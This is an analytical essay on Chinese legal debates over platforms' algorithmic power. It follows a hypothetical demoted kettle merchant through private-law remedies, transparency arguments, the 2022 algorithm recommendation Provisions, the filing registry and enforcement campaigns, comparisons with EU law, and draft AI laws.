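American courts have mostly refused to apply the Constitution to platforms. They ask whether a company's conduct counts as the state's, as it did in a 1946 case about a company-owned town. In a case about YouTube, one court held that hosting speech on a private site is not something only governments have traditionally done. Another court held that Twitter's moderation was protected speech. Liu Airu cites these cases to argue against the view that platforms perform public functions.

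Liu Airu thinks Chinese private law can constrain platforms in place of public law. In a 2023 case, a platform stopped the merchant Ningxia Qiyun from withdrawing its sales revenue. The court held that such a restriction needed a clear basis and a time limit, and that the platform had explained neither the violation nor how long it would withhold the money. The court relied on the private-law principle of fairness and ordered the platform to release the revenue that remained after the merchant had paid its penalty. The kettle merchant could use the same reasoning to demand an explanation and an end date.

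But the six Chinese judgments that Liu Airu cites for this approach all come from one court in Shanghai's Changning District and concern frozen revenue. The same court upheld the tenfold payments that Liu Quan criticises. A merchant has a much clearer claim to its own money than to a place on the first page of search results.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Liu Airu accepts that statutes may require platforms to be open and to treat users fairly, and objects mainly to calling these duties public law and to letting judges fill the gaps with constitutional rights. But "fairness" and "good faith" also leave judges plenty of room for their own views, so Liu Airu's objection to subjective balancing counts against the private-law solution too, though less strongly.

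### Fair procedure, disclosure and liability afterwards

Some scholars would concentrate on procedure. *算法与言论* ("Algorithms and speech"; Zuo Yilu, 2018) recounts how technology companies in the United States have argued that their algorithms' results are speech and that regulation would violate their freedom of expression. Courts had accepted this argument in the cases decided by then. Companies can also claim that their algorithms are trade secrets. Chen Jinghui, in a 2020 article quoted by Sun and Xiao, answers that once we recognise the importance of algorithmic power, algorithms become a matter of due process instead. Chen does not think the law's best response is to open the "black box" by exposing how the software works.

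This would suit the kettle merchant quite well. The merchant needs to know that the hotel's orders caused the demotion and needs a chance to show the invoice to someone who can reverse the demotion, but does not need the platform's code. A claim of trade secrecy is much weaker against this limited request than against a demand for the whole ranking system.

Sun and Xiao objected to treating algorithmic power purely as a matter of due process because procedure alone does not settle whether a rule is good. If the platform's rule demoted any shop with two hundred orders from one address, a fair hearing would establish that the hotel was real and then confirm the demotion. The merchant would need a substantive standard, such as proportionality, to challenge the rule itself.

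Ma Hui's (2025) *公共性视角下平台协议的法律规制研究* ("The regulation of platform agreements from a public perspective") extends procedural requirements to rule-making, arguing that platform agreements are now tools of power more than means of trade. Platforms should draft the agreements openly, let users take part, enforce them without bias and hear the people affected. A regulator should then supervise the platforms' self-regulation. The merchant could object to a crude rule before it took effect, although one objection among millions of users may count for little. Supervision by a regulator may matter more, because it can proceed even when merchants are afraid to sue.

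Scholars separately dispute how much a platform should disclose. In *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the principle of algorithmic transparency"), Shen Weiwei (2019) takes transparency to mean publishing an algorithm's source code, input data and outputs. Shen cites Zhang Linghan's 2019 article among works showing that lawyers widely accept this principle, but argues that such transparency is often neither feasible nor necessary.

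Shen's best example is Google, which once published the criteria behind its PageRank system. Low-quality and malicious sites used them to raise their rankings in search results. Google then became more secretive, and users got better results. If the shopping platform published exactly how it detects fake sales, dishonest sellers could learn to avoid detection, and the honest kettle merchant might lose even more business to them.

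Publication may also explain little. Most people cannot read code, complex programs interact in unexpected ways, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines it. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could inspect. Publishing a rule does not prove that the company followed it in a particular case.

Shen therefore prefers to hold people accountable after harm has occurred. When people used file-sharing software to spread pirated music, American courts came to focus less on technical differences between the programs and more on whether their makers had contributed to infringement. Under this approach, the kettle merchant could claim compensation for a wrongful demotion without having to understand the ranking system. But the merchant would have to know about the demotion, and would find it hard to prove what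 caused the fall in sales if the platform held all the records. So holding people accountable this way still requires some disclosure beforehand, even if source code is the wrong thing to disclose.

An Jincheng (2023) defends a broader idea of transparency in *算法透明层次论* ("On the levels of algorithmic transparency"). An argues that transparency helps people improve algorithms and prove what they did, and that it also has value in itself because it supports trust and human dignity. Techniques for explaining AI can provide several levels of transparency, some concerned with the whole model and others with what a user needs to understand, so the law could require different levels in different situations. Much of Shen's case concerns full publication of the code and data, and it is a far weaker objection to a duty to tell a merchant why their shop lost its place.

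### Loyalty and neutrality

Private law could also impose stricter duties than an ordinary contract does. *算法规制的私法进路* ("The private law approach to algorithmic regulation", 2021) treats an algorithm as a tool and holds the company that controls it responsible. It compares the relationship between that company and the people whose data it uses to a trust, in which one party manages something for another's benefit. The company would owe those people fiduciary duties of care, loyalty and disclosure. Huang Weiwen's *算法信任的法律性质* ("The legal nature of algorithmic trust", 2025) similarly describes trust in an algorithm as a special relationship of entrustment between its provider and its users.

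The kettle merchant could demand that the platform check its data carefully and disclose the information behind the demotion. But these duties come from rights over personal information, and a company that sells kettles has little personal information. A duty of loyalty is even harder to apply, because the platform cannot put the merchant's interests first while doing the same for buyers, who want it to remove fake sales, and rival merchants, who want the first page for themselves.

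Huang Shaokun (2025) proposes a duty of neutrality, which fits a marketplace better. *数字私权力与平台自我优待的法律规制* ("Digital private power and the regulation of self-preferencing by platforms") deals with platforms that favour their own business over that of other merchants. Huang Shaokun regards this as an abuse of private power and wants to rely less on competition law to address it, since that law regulates platforms from outside and its conditions are hard to meet. Courts would presume that the platform was at fault and use proportionality to decide whether it had acted unlawfully, with different standards for allocating resources, such as search traffic, and for keeping order. Merchants would also gain rights and more say in the platform's decisions.

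If the platform sold its own kettles and they rose in the results as the merchant's fell, this approach could help the merchant more than any of the others. The platform would have to justify its conduct, and the merchant would not have to prove that the platform dominated a market or intended harm. But if the platform sold no kettles and had mistaken a hotel for a fraud, it would not have favoured itself, so the merchant would again have to ask for notice, reasons and someone to check the invoice.

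## What China's algorithm rules adopted and what they left out

Since 1 March 2022, merchants in China have been able to cite a set of algorithm rules against platforms, the Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services (the 2022 Provisions). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. They apply to anyone in mainland China who provides internet information services using algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. They therefore cover marketplaces and delivery apps as well as news feeds.

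### What users, workers and shoppers gained

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) translates the 35 articles into English. Article 16 requires providers to tell users about their algorithms and to publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Under Article 17, providers must offer either results that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users delete the tags a system has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and bear liability "according to the law".

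That last phrase refers to other statutes, above all the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Its Article 24, which appears in English in Prighter's *Chapter II (Art. 13–37)*, covers automated decisions that use personal information. The decisions must be transparent and their results fair, and companies may not set unreasonably different prices for different people. When a decision has a significant impact on someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone, the two rights that Hao discusses.

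Article 24 would help a shopper more than the kettle merchant, since the ranking of a company's shop depends mostly on business data. To ask for an explanation under the 2022 Provisions, the merchant would have to show that it counts as a "user", a term the Provisions do not define, and that the demotion had a major influence on its interests. It could also complain through the channel that Article 22 requires, which must have a published procedure and time limits.

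Liu Quan wanted more than the Provisions require. A platform need not warn a merchant before demoting its shop, hear the merchant's defence or have a person check a hotel's orders. Merchants appeal to the company that made the decision. Article 30 also lets them complain to the authorities, who must deal with complaints promptly, but the Provisions create no independent reviewer and do not settle whether courts may judge a platform's rules unfair.

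The rules do not settle whether the duties they impose belong to public or private law. Article 4 lists principles familiar from administrative procedure (openness and transparency) alongside one familiar from contract law (good faith). The official Chinese text never uses 权力 (power). It uses 权利 (right) once, for consumers' right to fair trading, and otherwise uses 权益 (rights and interests), a looser term that commits the drafters to less.

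Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set working time and impose rewards and penalties. It does not say when a rider counts as an employee, the question behind Tian's account of employers' power. Article 21 prohibits platforms from using consumers' preferences and habits to set unreasonably different prices, the practice that scholars most often cite as an example of alienation. DigiChina notes that the August 2021 draft also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version removed those words.

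The Provisions' own penalties are small. A provider that breaks the rules on disclosure, user choice, complaints or filing faces a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000 at most. Alibaba's competition fine was about 180,000 times that maximum. For breaches of the articles on workers and prices, the Provisions set no penalty and refer the authorities to other laws. Some of those laws are much stricter. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover. But a regulator has to find a law that covers the breach, which is easier when a company uses personal data to set prices than when it gives workers impossible delivery times.

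### From news feeds to delivery riders

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the rules to the news app Toutiao, not to the scholars' worries about private power. Toutiao, made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok, chose stories by algorithm, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app matched readers with whatever interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. Days later the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

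The party had lost some of its control over which stories people saw, and it no longer had an editor to hold responsible. Much of the final text responds to this. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and set up ways for staff to intervene, so that front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows show suitable content. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the articles on work schedules and prices as later additions to this original purpose.

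The Provisions' article on workers has the clearest origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 per cent of the food delivery market. Their algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic, and some died. The investigation caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one, and the draft Provisions of the following month included protections for workers. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* investigation was the reason. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, though Sheehan does not name the advisers.

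Companies also had a say. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms, and technology companies joined the workshops that followed. The alliance drafted a self-discipline pledge and technical requirements. This shows that companies had access to the process, but not that they weakened the Provisions. Sheehan's best example of lobbying concerns a separate regulation on AI-generated media. Tencent's research institute argued that "deepfake" was a stigmatising word and promoted "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted the new term, along with a broader definition that may have brought more of Tencent's products under the rules.

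Legal scholars' influence is harder to establish. The CAC relies heavily on outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for one regulation, and asks some of them to draft parts of the text. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, called for a registry of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. During the consultations on the Provisions, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Sheehan treats both as possible sources of China's registry but does not claim to know which mattered more.

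Sheehan names Zhang Linghan among the academics who shape China's AI debates, but does not credit her with any article of the Provisions. Geopolitechs, a newsletter written by a close friend of hers, reports that she has contributed to consultations on AI regulation, so officials have probably heard her views. This does not show that they took the duty to explain, the ban on price discrimination or anything else from her 2019 article. They could have drawn instead on European data protection law, which already contained rules on automated decisions, and on common public complaints about price discrimination. The best-documented academic influence is that of sociologists: the *Renwu* article drew extensively on the work of Sun Ping and Zheng Guanghai, who had spent years surveying riders.

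### The registry and the campaigns

Algorithm filing applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider must submit its name, the algorithm's type and area of use, a self-assessment, and the text it proposes to publish. If the documents are complete, the regulator must accept the filing within 30 working days and issue a number, which the provider displays on its site or app. These providers must also carry out a security assessment under other state rules.

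Whether an algorithm must be filed depends on its political influence, not its control over someone's livelihood. Companies have interpreted this test broadly, and the first batch of filings, published in August 2022, ranged from search filters to an app with tips for parents. According to Meituan's entry, its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. A rider can learn something from that, but not how the system calculated the time for a particular order or why it withheld an order.

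The regulator receives much more information than the public does. Sheehan found a user manual for the registry in which the CAC asks which datasets were used in training and whether the input includes biometric or identity data. The CAC keeps these details private to protect trade secrets. This avoids the full publication that Shen criticises, but the public then depends on officials to understand what they receive. At one meeting with ByteDance, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites, officials knew so little of the technical details that the company's staff resorted to metaphors.

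Filing has also become much like a licence for chatbots, though it began as a modest form of disclosure. After chatbots spread in 2023, regulators began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe. A draft standard from October 2023 would have required a model to give acceptable answers to more than 90 per cent of sensitive prompts, including prompts about politics and ideology.

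Regulators have enforced the rules on workers and prices mostly through campaigns. The CAC ran one from April to December 2022, soon after the Provisions took effect, and told platforms to inspect their own algorithms. It ran another with three other departments from November 2024 to February 2025, which required platforms to look for feeds that trap people in narrow interests, manipulated rankings, delivery times that endanger riders, and price discrimination. In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of practices that food delivery, ride-hailing, shopping and travel platforms should avoid. It then called in 19 platforms and urged them to fix the problems on the list, as MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reports.

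By May, 14 platforms had adopted 63 measures and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Meituan alone announced 13 measures, including changes to overtime and order allocation, and promised to consult riders more widely. According to the regulator's account in Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), several platforms promised not to allocate orders by a worker's age, gender or order-taking record. The regulator also said that platforms had largely stopped fining riders for late deliveries and had promised not to charge people different prices for the same transaction based on their spending records or willingness to pay.

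Ending most lateness fines would be a real gain for riders. But the figures are counts of measures and promises, and the information about their effects comes from the regulator itself. The CAC also admitted that some platforms had corrected only selected problems and were reluctant to act until their competitors did. Riders who are still fined can cite a promise, but they depend on the regulator to enforce it.

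Regulators act against content on a much larger scale. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items by September and acted against over 49,000 accounts. It targeted false information, vulgar or violent material, impersonation and harm to minors. Removing a post is easier than establishing that a delivery time is unfair, so comparing the two sets of numbers is not a fair way to measure effort. The difference is still consistent with Sheehan's account of what the CAC was created to do.

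### Protection from companies and protection from the state

Critics can argue that the idea of algorithmic power has given the state a reason to control companies while leaving the state's own algorithms much freer. The Provisions offer good evidence for this. Article 14 bars platforms from using algorithms to manipulate trending searches or rankings in ways that influence public opinion or evade supervision. Article 11 requires them to intervene in trending searches so that approved values appear. The law thus forbids companies to interfere for their own ends but requires them to do so for the state's, producing the interweaving of public and private power that Zhang described.

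The state's own decisions mostly fall outside these rules. The entry *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies them as applying mainly to the private sector. A traffic authority that issues fines by camera, for example, would not have to file its algorithm, because it is not providing an information service. New York's directory, which one of the CAC's advisers had recommended as a model, covers only public agencies, while China's registry mainly covers companies. Sheehan concludes that Chinese rules on data and AI give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state.

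This objection does not fully apply to the Personal Information Protection Law, which covers state organs as well as companies. A citizen could in principle invoke Article 24 against an automated decision by a government office. But the law excuses state organs from giving notice where notice would impede their duties. The CAC, which coordinates the law's enforcement, is also part of the party-state, so someone whose health code was wrongly red would have needed one state authority willing to rule against another.

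Defenders of the rules can reply that most people encounter algorithms far more often on their phones than in government offices. A shopper can turn off personalised results, and a rider benefits from a longer delivery estimate whatever the regulator's motives were. An engineering manager at one delivery company told Sheehan that changing its algorithm had become a top priority at the time of the new rules. Sheehan does not show that riders' lives improved, and cites anecdotal evidence that their work remained gruelling.

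The rules are weaker on rights that workers might exercise together. While regulators were writing protections for riders, police were detaining leaders of riders' strikes, and they arrested a prominent labour organiser in 2021. In the scholars' terms, the state limited private power but gave workers few private rights to limit it themselves, so their protection depends on officials continuing to take their side.

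The duties that EU law places on companies look similar. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricted decisions made solely by automated means and gave people a right to human intervention. China's Article 24 resembles it. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) overlooked Article 22 when it described a void in the regulation of algorithms that China was moving to fill. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, also requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems, and the largest must offer a version that does not rely on profiling.

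The Chinese and EU systems differ more over who checks the company. Under the Digital Services Act, a user can take a dispute over a removed post to a certified body outside the platform. The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The 2022 Provisions contain none of these requirements. EU data protection law also applies to most public authorities and requires independent supervisors. EU law has no equivalent of the Provisions' duty to promote "mainstream value orientations". The kettle merchant would have similar rights to information under both systems, but a better chance in the EU of reaching someone independent of both the platform and the government.

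### Two draft laws and no statute

A general AI law could fill some of these gaps, and two of the scholars who developed the theory have led teams that drafted competing versions. Zhou Hui, who argued that private companies can hold power, led the team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that published a Model AI Law in August 2023. Zhang Linghan led the group behind the Scholars' Proposal of March 2024, which Geopolitechs describes as a key reference for understanding China's approach to AI legislation.

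The first version of the Model Law would require a permit for AI on a list of higher-risk products and services, and only filing for the rest. The Scholars' Proposal puts heavier duties on "critical" AI and has a separate chapter on users' rights and interests. Both therefore rely largely on managing risk. A permit depends on how much harm a system might do, whereas a restraint on power would also have to cover how the developer treats people who depend on the system. If a developer suddenly cuts off a small company whose whole business runs on its model, the company is in the kettle merchant's position and needs notice, reasons and an appeal, even if the model is safe. The Scholars' Proposal comes closer to this concern because it starts partly from the user's rights, but rights against a harmful system do not by themselves limit a developer's authority.

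The government has adopted neither draft. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI bill, and the 2025 plan replaced it with a general aim of legislating for AI's healthy development. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. The national legislature's plan was more cautious. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Put encouraging innovation and supporting development first") reports that under this plan the bodies concerned should research and draft legislation, and the legislature would consider a bill if circumstances allowed. In November the news outlet Caixin reported that China still had no unified national AI law and that officials intended to speed up work on one.

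Smaller changes may come sooner. In July 2026 the CAC proposed expanding the general rules on internet services from 27 articles to 94. Those rules are one of the legal bases of the 2022 Provisions. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) describes the draft as a single framework to replace two decades of piecemeal regulation.

Scholars advising on the AI law now talk mostly about development. In an interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences puts innovation first and wants room for companies to experiment and make mistakes. Zhi would also move algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-level law, to give them more authority. Dai Xin of Peking University wants the law to set out who decides each matter and by what procedure. Dai's proposal is closer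 to the older debate about power and could apply to public bodies as well as companies.

Zhang (2026) herself defends the piecemeal approach in *Progressive AI regulation*, praising China's "small, fast and targeted" rules, which respond to problems as they appear and build on one another. She follows their development from the 2022 Provisions, through rules on deepfakes and chatbots, to the 2026 rules on AI companions, and expects them to lead to a more comprehensive law. She still maintains that algorithms are not neutral tools, but she writes about risks rather than algorithmic power. The article is a short opinion piece for foreign readers in a state newspaper, so it is weak evidence that she has abandoned the concept.

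Zhang's argument fits the case of the delivery riders well. Less than a year passed between the *Renwu* investigation and the draft rules, and a general statute would probably have taken longer. But that speed depended on a magazine that could publish the story and a regulator that wanted to act on it, and neither is assured when the algorithm belongs to the state. Zhang also approves of making service providers responsible for managing their technology suppliers and their users. Providers need power over users to do this, and the rules she praises give users few ways to contest how that power is used.
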